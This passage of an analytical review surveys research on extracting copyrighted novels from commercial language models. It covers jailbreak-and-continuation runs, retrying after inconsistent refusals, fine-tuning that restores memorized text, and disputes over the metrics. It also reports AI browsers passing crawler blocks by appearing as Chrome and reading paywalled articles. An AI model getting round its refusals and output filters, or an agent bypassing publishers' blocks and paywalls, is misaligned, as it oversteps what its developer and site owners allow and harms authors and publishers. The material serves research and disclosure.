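2. It merges neighboring blocks if no more than two words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ by at most one word.
3. It drops every block shorter than 20 words.
4. It merges again, this time across gaps of up to ten words that differ by at most three.
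5. It drops every block shorter than 100 words.
6. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that are left and divides by the number of words in the book.

Suppose a model reproduces 60 words of a novel, garbles the next eight, and then reproduces 50 more. The gap is too wide for the first merge, but both blocks are long enough to pass the first cut. The second merge joins them into a block that counts as 110 words, since the eight garbled words are excluded. If the second block had only 35 words, the merged block would have 95 and the program would discard all of it.

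The order of the steps also affects the result. Blocks of 90 and 15 words with five words between them would total 105 words if joined, but the program drops the shorter block before it can join the two, and then drops the longer one as well. The rule is much stricter than the usual 50-token minimum. Passages that appear out of order may not count, and a passage that the model repeats counts only once. An output therefore likely contains more memorized text than its nv-recall indicates.

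Near-verbatim recall doesn't measure how usable the output is. In its run on *The Hobbit*, Claude wrote about 167,000 words, and about 67,000 of them matched the book. A reader without a copy of the original would have trouble telling the real text from the rest.

The measure also does not count imitations. When the team asked GPT-4.1 for *A Game of Thrones*, the model wrote scenes with the book's characters, setting and events in mostly different words. All four models produced similar material. Copyright can cover more than word-for-word copying, but the team did not study these imitations systematically.

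### The first Harry Potter novel

Across the four models, Ahmed and colleagues recovered the most text from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs in the table are for the continuation requests.

| Model | nv-recall | Jailbreak attempts | Continuation requests | Cost | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words |
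| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words |

Gemini's longest passage covers more than a tenth of the novel. Even GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words before refusing to continue after the first chapter. The detailed results at the back of the paper give slightly lower recall for all four models, including 92.3 percent for Claude and 74.0 percent for Gemini, but the difference doesn't affect any of the conclusions.

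Claude's run was expensive because the API charges for input as well as output, and each request contained the whole conversation up to that point. The run used about 118,000 output tokens but 29 million input tokens. The bill for Gemini excludes the many other combinations of settings the researchers tried on this novel before choosing the one in the table. All of Gemini's continuation runs on the novel together cost about $171.

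### The other books

The other results are very different. The table gives nv-recall for the other books, based on the paper's detailed figures. "Failed" means the model did not pass the opening test.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1984* | 95.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
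| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | failed | 0% | 0% |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | failed | 0.1% | 0% |
| *The Duchess War* | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| *The Great Gatsby* (public domain) | 97.5% | not run | 9.4% | 14.8% |
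| *Frankenstein* (public domain) | 94.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| *The Society of Unknowable Objects* (control) | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The team completed 38 continuation runs on books still under copyright, including the first Harry Potter novel. Thirty runs recovered 10 percent of the book or less, and 18 of those recovered less than 1 percent. Gemini and Grok each passed 10 percent on only one copyrighted book, the first Harry Potter. Only Claude produced nearly complete copies, of four books, two of them in the public domain. Most of the books tested were ones that another model was known to have memorized, so a random selection from a library would presumably have yielded much less.

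All four models failed the opening test on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel by Courtney Milan. It is far less famous than the other books, and fewer copies and quotations of it probably circulate online.

Extraction failed in the same way, as it should have, for the control, Gareth Brown's *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which came out on July 31, 2025, months after the training data of all four models ended. One book is a weak control, and since no model got past its opening, the researchers never applied nv-recall to a long output for a book the models could not have seen. The 100-word minimum protects better against false alarms. The other books also came out years before the models' training data ended, and the researchers gave the models only their opening words.

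Models that passed the opening test did not always reproduce much more of the book. Claude continued the first lines of *Catch-22* perfectly and then wrote about 75,000 words, of which only 243 counted as text recovered from the novel. Opening lines are among the most quoted parts of a famous novel, so a model can memorize them without memorizing much else. Claude's most expensive run cost $189 and recovered 2 percent of *Beloved*.

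Some of the middling figures reflect the limit on requests more than how much the model had memorized. Claude reached its limit of 600 requests on *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* after writing fewer than 97,000 words, while the book has about 198,000. Nearly three quarters of what it wrote matched the book, but it could not have scored much above 49 percent even if all of it had matched.

A small percentage of a long book can also be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* comes to about 3,700 words, or roughly a dozen printed pages. These figures are easy to misread. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word from leading AI* captioned a chart as showing that GPT-4.1 and Gemini had reproduced nearly all of *A Game of Thrones*, when the bars showed how much of the text was missing.

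### GPT-4.1, one chapter at a time

GPT-4.1 may have scored low because it memorized little beyond the first chapters, or because its refusals cut the recitation short. In the main runs it always refused eventually, and any text the team extracted came from the first chapter.

Ahmed and colleagues also ran the procedure separately on each chapter. They used the chapter's first sentence as the opening, searched for a new jailbreak, and asked for the rest. GPT-4.1 could refuse a request several times and then, after a delay, fulfill the identical request, so the program waited and tried again after each refusal.

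This recovered more text than the original runs. GPT-4.1 had therefore memorized text that the simpler procedure missed, partly because the model refused to continue at the end of chapter one. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers now supplied a real sentence from every chapter and put in much more effort. Their continuation requests to GPT-4.1 for the first Harry Potter novel cost up to $22 in total, compared with $1.37 for the main run.

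Best-of-N changes the request on each try, but because the refusals were inconsistent, repeating the same words also eventually worked. A developer that tests each request only once would record a refusal and miss that the same request can later succeed.

The team also ran a few informal trials, not included in their results, in the companies' own chat apps. In ChatGPT's web app they obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not do reliably through the API. The procedure also worked in Claude's app. These trials don't suggest that the apps' extra layers of protection make extraction harder, but there were too few to be sure.

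### How far the results reach

Ahmed and colleagues largely limited their claims to what happened in particular runs. For each model, book and group of settings, they usually reported the run that recovered the most text. Gemini's results varied a great deal across the nine combinations of settings tested on every book, and the combination that worked best for Harry Potter was not the best for some of the others. The main reported figures are therefore closer to what a determined person could achieve than to what an ordinary user would encounter.

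These figures are also not upper limits, because the team tried one jailbreak on two of the models and none on the others, and generally started from one place in each book. A different approach extracted more chapters from GPT-4.1.

The runs also don't support a ranking of the models, because Claude's high scores may reflect heavier memorization, settings that happened to suit it, or the larger number of requests it received. They are hard to repeat because commercial systems change without notice. Cost limited the number of books tested, since a single run with Claude often cost more than $100. At that price, the method is not a practical alternative to buying a paperback, and the researchers repeat a remark from the Llama study that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

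Alex Reisner drew a much broader conclusion from the two studies in *The Atlantic*, arguing that training is a form of compression and that language models copy instead of learning. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag disputes this reading in *The Fallacy of Compression*, where he calls the idea "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading." The measurements support Sag for the training data as a whole. A compressed archive gives back every file it contains, while Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well under 1 percent of the random passages from Books3. But the comparison with a stored copy is much harder to dismiss for the handful of books that a model can recite from beginning to end.

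### What the developers did

The team informed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025, and promised to wait 90 days before publishing. Such a delay is common in computer security and gives a company time to repair a flaw before outsiders learn how to exploit it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. Ahmed and colleagues mention no reply from xAI and describe no specific repair by any of the four companies.

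On November 29, the researchers noticed that the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series was no longer available in Claude's app. The paper doesn't connect the withdrawal with the disclosure, and companies routinely retire old models. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, but the researchers did not say which. They published the paper in January 2026.

The repetition prompt of 2023 was such a strange request that OpenAI could block it with little inconvenience to users. But people routinely ask assistants to continue a piece of writing, so a developer can't forbid that request and has to recognize copied text in the output instead.

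## Does fine-tuning undo the safeguards?

The jailbreaks and continuation requests described so far all worked on a model as its developer sells it, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. A customer uploads sample requests with the answers it wants, the developer trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the API. A game studio might do this to get dialogue in a consistent voice.

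In a 2025 sequel to the repetition-prompt study, Nasr, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to extract training data from ChatGPT. They trained it to go back to continuing text, which undid part of its chat training. The fine-tuned model produced memorized snippets of 50 tokens or more, including pieces of news articles. It produced some in response to random prompts and others in response to a real prefix.

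Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless examples could damage a model's safety training, and that as few as ten harmful ones could undo it.

These results concerned only short snippets or refusals in general. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, released in March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to extract whole books from fine-tuned models without giving them any of the text as a prefix. (Xinyue Liu, the first author, is not the Liu of the SHIELD study.) The paper became one of the most disputed in the field.

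### Training a model to expand summaries

The team divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarized every excerpt at about half its length, naming the characters and following the original sentence order. Each fine-tuning example paired a summary with the real excerpt, so the model learned to turn a description of a scene into the author's prose, which is much the same task that commercial writing assistants perform.

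The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. After fine-tuning, they gave each model summaries of excerpts from books left out of the fine-tuning set and collected 100 outputs per excerpt.

GPT-4o didn't refuse these requests before fine-tuning. It wrote a scene that followed the summary in its own words, and across all 81 books its longest match with the original was 26 words. Fine-tuning therefore made the model often recite the original text instead of paraphrasing, rather than breaking down a refusal.

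### How the coverage score works

Liu and colleagues report their main results as book memorization coverage, or bmc@5. This is the share of a book's words that fall within matches of five or more words, pooled over all the outputs. For each output, the program does the following:

1. It finds every run of at least five consecutive words that the output shares with any part of the book, ignoring punctuation.
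2. It removes words from a run if they belong to a five-word sequence that also appears in the prompt, because the model may simply have copied them. It discards whatever is left of the run if that is shorter than five words.
3. It marks the remaining words as covered in the book.

After the program has gone through all the outputs, it divides the number of covered words by the length of the book. The example below is invented and much shorter than a real excerpt.

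| | Text |
|---|---|
| Excerpt | Marta locked the boathouse at dusk and walked up the hill with the wet rope over her shoulder. Nobody in the village had seen her brother since the great storm. |
| Summary | Marta shuts the boathouse in the evening and climbs the hill with a wet rope. Nobody in the village had news of her brother after a storm. |
| Output | It was dark when Marta closed the boathouse and walked up the hill, the wet rope over her shoulder dripping on the stones. Nobody in the village had seen her brother, and nobody asked. |

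The output shares three runs of words with the excerpt. "And walked up the hill" (five words) and "the wet rope over her shoulder" (six words) both count. "Nobody in the village had seen her brother" has eight words, but the first five also appear in the summary. Removing those leaves three, which is too few to count. The output therefore covers 11 of the excerpt's 30 words, or 37 percent.

Now suppose another output contains "Marta locked the boathouse at dusk" and a third contains "her brother since the great storm." Together the three outputs cover 23 words, or 77 percent, although no match is longer than six words. The first 11 words of the excerpt now form one continuous covered block, but no single output contains all of it. Near-verbatim recall would be zero because it ignores anything under 100 words.

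### What the fine-tuned models produced

In the within-author tests, the researchers held back one book by an author, fine-tuned each model on the author's other books, and tested it on the held-back book. They did this for 30 books by 15 authors. Coverage averaged 35 percent and reached 61 percent for GPT-4o on Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*. The longest unbroken match in a single output was 406 words, which DeepSeek produced from Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*.

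To check whether training on one novelist only makes a model better at imitating that novelist, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on books by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. Coverage averaged 49 percent. The table shows some of the GPT-4o results.

| Book | Coverage before fine-tuning | Coverage after | Longest match in one output | Separate matches over 20 words |
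|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *Twilight* | 9.9% | 85.9% | 462 words | 899 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 8.2% | 57.0% | 201 words | 391 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Testaments* | 5.6% | 37.4% | 31 words | 2 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

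The higher average doesn't mean that training on a different author works better, because the two tests used different books and the cross-author list has more worldwide bestsellers. Coverage tended to be higher for books with more ratings on Goodreads. GPT-4o produced hundreds of long matches from Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* but almost none from its much newer sequel, *The Testaments*.

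Fine-tuning on other authors gave similar results to fine-tuning on Murakami. The researchers repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, and coverage differed by only about 3 percent on average from that of the Murakami-trained models on the same books.

In the continuation experiments, GPT-4.1 never got past the opening test for *The Da Vinci Code*. GPT-4o's result for that novel suggests that GPT-4.1 may have been refusing to recite text it had memorized, although the results aren't directly comparable because the models are different.

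### Why Murakami's novels unlock other people's

Murakami's novels don't contain the text of *Twilight*, so GPT-4o must already have had the *Twilight* passages it produced in its weights, at least the ones too long to be coincidence. The fine-tuning made it more likely to produce them.

Liu and colleagues tested what the fine-tuning data has to contain. They trained one version of the models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and another on 5,736 short stories by a GPT model, which they attributed to a made-up author. They tested both versions on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Woolf worked about as well as training on Murakami, so a customer would not need to upload any copyrighted books. The invented stories worked much less well. Each cell in the next table gives coverage, then the longest match in one output.

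| Model | Trained on Murakami | Trained on synthetic stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3%; 425 words | 19.4%; 18 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8%; 326 words | 28.2%; 64 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.6%; 244 words | 20.3%; 90 words |

The researchers think this difference arose because the models had almost certainly been trained on Woolf and Murakami before fine-tuning. If a model can already recite some of the answers in its fine-tuning set, reciting is an easy way to match them, and the behavior may carry over to other books. A model can't recite a newly invented story it has never seen. The explanation is plausible, but the test used only one book, and the synthetic stories differ from the novels in style as well as in familiarity.

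The revised paper adds a more direct test using Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model in the same family as the one that reproduced the first Harry Potter novel. Meta published both the base model and an instruction-tuned version, which it trained further to follow requests. The base model reproduced much of the test books, while the instruction-tuned version reproduced very little, about the same as the unmodified GPT-4o. After the researchers fine-tuned that version on Murakami, it regained most of the recall, including for two French novels, even though the fine-tuning text was all in English.

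Outsiders can't make this before-and-after comparison with GPT or Gemini, because their developers don't release the base versions. In Llama, instruction training had hidden the memorized text without removing it. The same is probably true of the commercial models, since they behaved like Llama at the two stages the researchers could test.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove an output filter. The fine-tuned Gemini often returned an empty answer with Google's recitation code, and some of these responses named the book. Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to the filter. Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* was among the books that triggered it, but Gemini's other outputs still covered 85 percent of that book. With 100 tries per excerpt, a filter has to catch nearly everything to make much difference.

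How the books got into the models is less certain. The researchers took the 50 longest matches from each book and searched for them in two collections of public web text totaling more than eight trillion tokens. Passages missing from these collections would suggest that the models learned from complete books rather than online excerpts. An exact search failed to find 61 percent of the passages, but that figure fell to 26 percent when capital letters and punctuation were ignored. One of the paper's own examples of a missing passage, from *Divergent*, is on a website in the collection, where extra text interrupts it. All but one of the 81 books also appear in Books3 or in LibGen, another pirated collection, so complete copies were easy to find, but neither finding proves which copies the companies used.

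### Too many short matches

Cooper published a detailed critique in September 2026, after people involved in copyright suits, or considering one, asked about the paper. Cooper mainly argues that the headline percentages don't measure memorization. Liu and colleagues revised the paper on November 6. They don't mention the critique, but several additions address its objections.

One objection is that a five-word match is too short, since the usual minimum is about 37 words. Anyone describing a scene can use the same five words as a novelist by chance. Of 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper counted 24 in which coverage was between 20 and 51 percent but no output had a match of more than 20 words with the excerpt it was meant to produce. *The Client* in the table above is one of them.

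Cooper also complained that the paper didn't show how much of the coverage came from short matches. The revision shows this by assigning each covered word to the longest match that includes it.

| Length of match | Within-author tests | Cross-author tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10 to 19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

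Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6 percent of covered words that fall in matches of 50 words or more as evidence that the coverage does not come from short generic matches. For the average book, it looks more like evidence for Cooper's side. Average cross-author coverage was 49 percent, so these longer matches make up a little under 3 percent of a typical book. In the within-author tests, they make up about half of 1 percent.

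Some books are far above the average, though. In GPT-4o's outputs, matches of at least 50 words cover 68.9 percent of *Coraline* and 43.6 percent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. In Gemini's, they cover 41.6 percent of *Sapiens*. The next-highest result is 24.1 percent, so long passages covered a large share of only a few books in the study.

The longest single matches don't depend on the coverage score. After training on Murakami, GPT-4o produced an unbroken match of more than 100 words from 27 of the 51 books. In the within-author tests, it did so for seven of 30. Before fine-tuning, it had not produced a match of even 30 words from any of them. Cooper accepts that a model could not plausibly produce a 200-word match by chance or from a summary, but objects to treating short matches as the same kind of evidence.

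### Did the summaries supply the words?

Cooper also objects that the prompts could leak some of the author's wording, as RECAP's scene notes could. The program removes a match only if the same five words appear together in the summary. In the invented example, the summary mentions a hill and a wet rope, and the model could easily have written both counted matches without having seen the book. Cooper also found that the released code for GPT-4o tells the model to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave nothing out, an instruction the paper doesn't mention.

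In the revision, Liu and colleagues tested whether summaries that contained more of the original led to more extraction. For 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they compared four measures of overlap between summary and excerpt with the longest match the model produced. All four correlations were close to zero (between −0.09 and 0.09). On average, a summary contained 57 percent of the names in the excerpt but only 20 percent of its other significant words, so the model had to get most of the excerpt's vocabulary from elsewhere.

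That is good evidence that the summaries don't explain the longest matches, but Cooper's complaint was about the short ones. Short matches hardly affect this test, because it uses only the longest match for each excerpt. GPT-4o also wrote all the summaries to the same instructions. If every summary helps by roughly the same amount, they will raise every coverage score without producing a correlation.

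More persuasively, the team found that the models often responded to a summary of one excerpt with text from a different part of the book. Given a summary of the butler's argument about dignity in *The Remains of the Day*, DeepSeek reproduced about 150 words from a later passage on the same theme. The same excerpt of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. A summary can't supply the wording of a passage it doesn't describe, so the models must have recalled these passages from training.

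When a model produced text from the wrong excerpt, that excerpt was among the 10 percent closest in meaning to the summary 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent for excerpts picked at random. This suggests that the models retrieve memorized text by its subject as well as by the words just before it, which would explain why a summary can work in place of a prefix.

The problem with the summaries does weaken a separate claim in the paper, that models from different companies memorize the same parts of the same books. The scores of any two models correlate at 0.90 or more across the books, and the covered words overlap nearly as much between two models as between two batches of outputs from one model. Liu and colleagues attribute both patterns to shared training data. But all three models received the same summaries, and if the summaries led them to produce the same short phrases,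 their coverage would overlap even where they had memorized nothing. Repeating the comparison with only the long matches would help separate the two explanations.

### The missing test on new books

Cooper's preferred remedy is a negative control like RECAP's, using books published after the models' training data ended. The control would have to repeat the whole procedure on these books, with the same fine-tuning and with summaries of excerpts from them.

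Liu and colleagues instead added two controls using unrelated books. In the first, they compared two such books directly, and an average of 0.90 percent of one book's words lay in matches with the other. In the second, they compared each book with the outputs that the fine-tuned models had written for an unrelated book, and the average was 11.10 percent.

The second figure is more relevant because it reflects how much text goes into each score. With 100 outputs per excerpt, a model can cover a ninth of a novel it wasn't asked to write. That is still far below the averages of 35 and 49 percent in the main tests, and Liu and colleagues conclude that their scores reflect genuine memorization.

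The control doesn't show how much the summaries raise the score, however, because each output was written for a different novel, with different characters and events, from the one it is scored against. The figure for an unseen book with its own summaries would probably be higher than 11 percent, but nobody knows by how much. Scores in the second control had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the lowest results in the main tests, around 20 percent, are only about two standard deviations above the control's average. Scores in the twenties with no long matches are therefore poor evidence of memorization. A score of 70 or 80 percent is much harder to explain without memorization, especially when there are also hundreds of long matches.

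Cooper points out that the original paper described the result of its synthetic-story test as near-zero extraction, even though GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4 percent. That was three times its score before fine-tuning, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. If 19.4 percent coverage counts as close to nothing in a control, the same score in the main results can't mean that a model has memorized a fifth of the book. ICML accepted the paper for 2026, and the abstract on the conference website still includes the phrase "near-zero extraction." Liu and colleagues removed it from the revised abstract.

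Cooper suspects that training on real literary prose may simply make a model better at turning a detailed summary into wording like a novelist's. That could explain some of the gap in coverage between the Murakami and synthetic versions, but not why GPT-4o's longest match grew from 18 words to 425.

### What 85 to 90 percent of a book means

Both versions of the abstract report that the models reproduced "up to 85-90%" of books they were not fine-tuned on. Only three of the 243 results are that high: GPT-4o on *Coraline* and *Twilight*, and Gemini on *Sapiens*. Even those three scores are easy to misunderstand, because each adds up pieces from 100 attempts at every excerpt. The pieces are surrounded by sentences that the model made up, and some come from other parts of the book. A person would need the real book to tell which sentences are genuine and to put them in order.

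The paper's figures for continuous blocks have the same weakness. In *The Hunger Games*, the longest block of consecutive covered words is 3,761 words, but the longest match in any one output was 467 words. The rest of the block comes from joining and overlapping matches in different outputs, as in the boathouse example.

Claude reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel in order, starting from a single sentence, so someone who had never seen the book could have read most of it. The fine-tuning study's closest result was for *Coraline*, but the researchers needed a summary of every excerpt, and they used the book to write those summaries.

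Cooper's final objection is cost. Liu and colleagues give no figure in either version of the paper, although Cooper raised the subject with them by email before its release. They do cite expense as the reason they tested only GPT-4o on all 81 books without fine-tuning. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o part of the study alone cost between $11,500 and $14,400, of which fine-tuning accounted for only about $300 and generating text for nearly all the rest. That is roughly $140 to $180 per book for a collection of scattered passages, which makes no sense as a way to avoid paying for a novel.

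Extracting a single passage is far cheaper. At the prices Cooper used, 100 outputs for one excerpt cost less than a dollar, not counting the fine-tuning. The user would still need a detailed summary of the passage. All the summaries in the study came from the real text, so the study doesn't show how well a rough description from memory would work.

Unintended copying is a more likely problem than piracy. A company could fine-tune a model on public-domain novels to build a writing assistant. A customer who then described a scene similar to one in a famous book might get back a paragraph of that book, with nothing to mark it as someone else's work.

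## Do AI browsers get around paywalls and crawler blocks?

An assistant with web access can open an article and read it, so it doesn't need to have memorized the text. In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. The AI search company Perplexity already had a similar browser, Comet, and Microsoft's Edge had a comparable mode. Users of these browsers can give a task to an agent, which opens pages, clicks and types by itself.

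AI tools were getting around paywalls before AI browsers existed. OpenAI tested a browsing feature for ChatGPT in May 2023 and quickly withdrew it when it emerged that people could use it to read paywalled articles, according to the Reuters Institute's *ChatGPT is now online*.

### How websites keep machines out

The mildest measure is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should not open. The owner can write separate rules for each visitor by name. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when needed to answer a user's question. A newspaper can disallow the first and allow the other two. But robots.txt is only a request, and software can still open a listed page by ignoring the file or never reading it.

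A crawler block is stronger than robots.txt because the website's server refuses to send the page. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, checks each request for the names, network addresses and behavior of known bots. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that these blocks do protect better than robots.txt but have limits. One is that the block has to recognize the visitor. Software identifies itself in a line called the user agent, which can contain any name, including an ordinary browser's.

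Paywalls come in two types. With a client-side paywall, the server sends the whole article and the reader's browser covers it with a box asking for a subscription, but software that reads the page's code can still find the text. With a server-side paywall, the server withholds the article until the reader logs in to a paying account.

### The Atlas and Comet tests

Shortly after Atlas came out, Aisvarya Chandrasekar and Klaudia Jaźwińska of Columbia University's Tow Center asked Atlas and Comet for the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in *MIT Technology Review*. Both browsers retrieved it (*How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). When given the same prompt, the ordinary ChatGPT and Perplexity chatbots replied that they could not open the article because the magazine had blocked their companies' crawlers.

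The crawler block didn't stop the browsers because the agent in Atlas looked to websites like a person using Chrome. They also got past the paywall because *MIT Technology Review* uses a client-side one, as do *National Geographic* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg use server-side paywalls, which an AI browser can pass only once its user has logged in.

The crawler block, rather than the paywall, probably protected the article from the chatbots. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the page fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the software that opens a page when a user's question requires it. The fetchers read the text in a page's code but showed no sign of running its scripts, the small programs that sites commonly use to put up a paywall overlay.

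Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska also tried two publications whose owners were suing OpenAI. Atlas seemed to avoid opening such sites, while Comet did not. When they asked Atlas to summarize an article from *PCMag*, it pieced one together from tweets about the article, syndicated copies, citations in other outlets and related coverage. In July 2025, Henk van Ess, a specialist in online research, had described agents doing this. When they asked for a summary of a *New York Times* article, Atlas instead summarized reporting from *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post*, Reuters and the Associated Press, three of which had licensing deals with OpenAI.

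Columbia Journalism Review describes only one article from each of three publications, and doesn't report how many times the researchers tried each request or how closely the retrieved text matched the original. The tests show that the browsers could do these things in October 2025, but not how often they did.

Gadgets 360, an Indian technology site, apparently failed to repeat the main result. MediaPost's *Pushing Past The Paywall*, relying on another newspaper's account, says the browsers denied the site access when it tried the same request after the article appeared. A summary of the site's own November 3 report, on NDTV's *Chatgpt Atlas* topic page, also says its tests could not replicate the finding. The companies may have changed their products, or the agents may behave differently from one attempt to the next, but these accounts are too brief to tell which.

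### Was a safeguard evaded?

Reading hidden text, reassembling an article from traces, and summarizing other sources are very different acts. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s Atlas browser sidesteps NYT and PCMag blocks* nevertheless treats the *PCMag* and *Times* results as a single workaround and mentions the paywall result alongside them.

The browsers did get past a safeguard when they read the hidden *MIT Technology Review* article. The magazine had refused the companies' bots, and the browsers got in because they didn't look like bots. It's harder to judge whether they also bypassed the paywall, since the magazine's server had sent the article to a visitor who hadn't paid, and the agents didn't need to guess a password or break encryption. Still, the subscription box made it clear that the article was for subscribers. Atlas also fell short of OpenAI's Model Spec, under which the assistant should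 decline to bypass a paywall.

An agent that reads a 9,000-word article to answer one question shows the user much less of the text than one that prints the whole article. OpenAI may now limit how much its models print. In tests that Chen and colleagues ran in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini declined to quote more than 25 words from a web page. The only evidence for this figure is the model's own reply, and the researchers found no OpenAI document that states it. If the limit also applies to OpenAI's browsing agents, they could still read an article behind an overlay but should refuse to print it in full.

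In the *PCMag* case, Atlas never opened the original page, so the block on that page worked. Whether Atlas evaded the block depends on what the block was for. Atlas's user still got the article's contents, and a block on one site can't prevent that once copies and quotations are on others. Reading a syndicated copy may be proper, because the publisher has usually sold another outlet the right to print it. It also matters how much of the original wording the agent reproduces. Atlas wrote a summary. An agent that reassembled the original paragraphs would be reproducing the article, but Columbia Journalism Review doesn't report that Atlas did this.

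Atlas avoided the *Times* and summarized coverage from other publications, most of which had agreements with OpenAI, so it did not evade any restrictions. This is roughly what a publisher that blocks OpenAI is asking for. The *Times* is still harmed commercially, because someone who asked for its story got its competitors' reporting. A publisher therefore loses the reader whether or not it blocks the agent. The user may also miss information that was exclusive to the article.

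### Does an agent count as its user?

Developers argue that opening a page because a person asked for it is different from a crawler collecting it on its own schedule. They say that if the person could open the page in a browser, the agent should be able to open it for them. In December 2025, OpenAI removed a commitment to follow robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, and it now says the file's rules "may not apply" because users initiate these visits. Perplexity takes the same position. Google wrote in March 2026 that its own user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, according to PPC Land (2026). Anthropic disagrees and says all three of its bots obey robots.txt, including the one that opens pages for users. The robots.txt standard covers crawlers and doesn't address visits that a user triggers.

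The argument is strongest when a subscriber has logged in to a newspaper's site and asks the agent to summarize an article. It is much weaker for the *MIT Technology Review* article, where the agent gave the user more than they could have read alone. A person without a subscription who opened that page would have seen a box in place of the text.

One reply in support of publishers is that they put pages online for people to look at. Cloudflare argues that an ad on a page is a sign that the owner wanted a human visitor, and that nobody sees the ad when an agent extracts the text.

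Publishers can also object that some AI systems reuse a page fetched for one user to answer others. Chen and colleagues had one account ask about a page on their own website, then had a second account ask about another detail on the same page. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's systems answered the second account from the stored copy in every completed trial, without visiting the site again. Google's fetched the page again each time. A person's browser doesn't share its saved pages with strangers, so a fetcher that does is acting for more than the user who asked. A publisher that charges per visit would be paid once, however many answers came from the stored copy. The tests covered chatbots' fetchers, not AI browsers, which may handle pages differently.

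American courts have considered part of this dispute in a case about shopping. Amazon told Perplexity to keep Comet's agent off its store. Perplexity let its users continue and got around Amazon's block by not sending a user-agent string that identified the software, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stay away while the case went on. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order, holding that under this law the person, not the agent, does the "accessing." The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

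The ruling supports the developers' view that a visit by an agent counts as a visit by its user. But the court was deciding whether Amazon was likely to win under hacking law, not whether an agent may copy an article, and websites can still block agents by technical means. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that publishers now face agents that "no statute lets them bar."

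### New blocks and new standards

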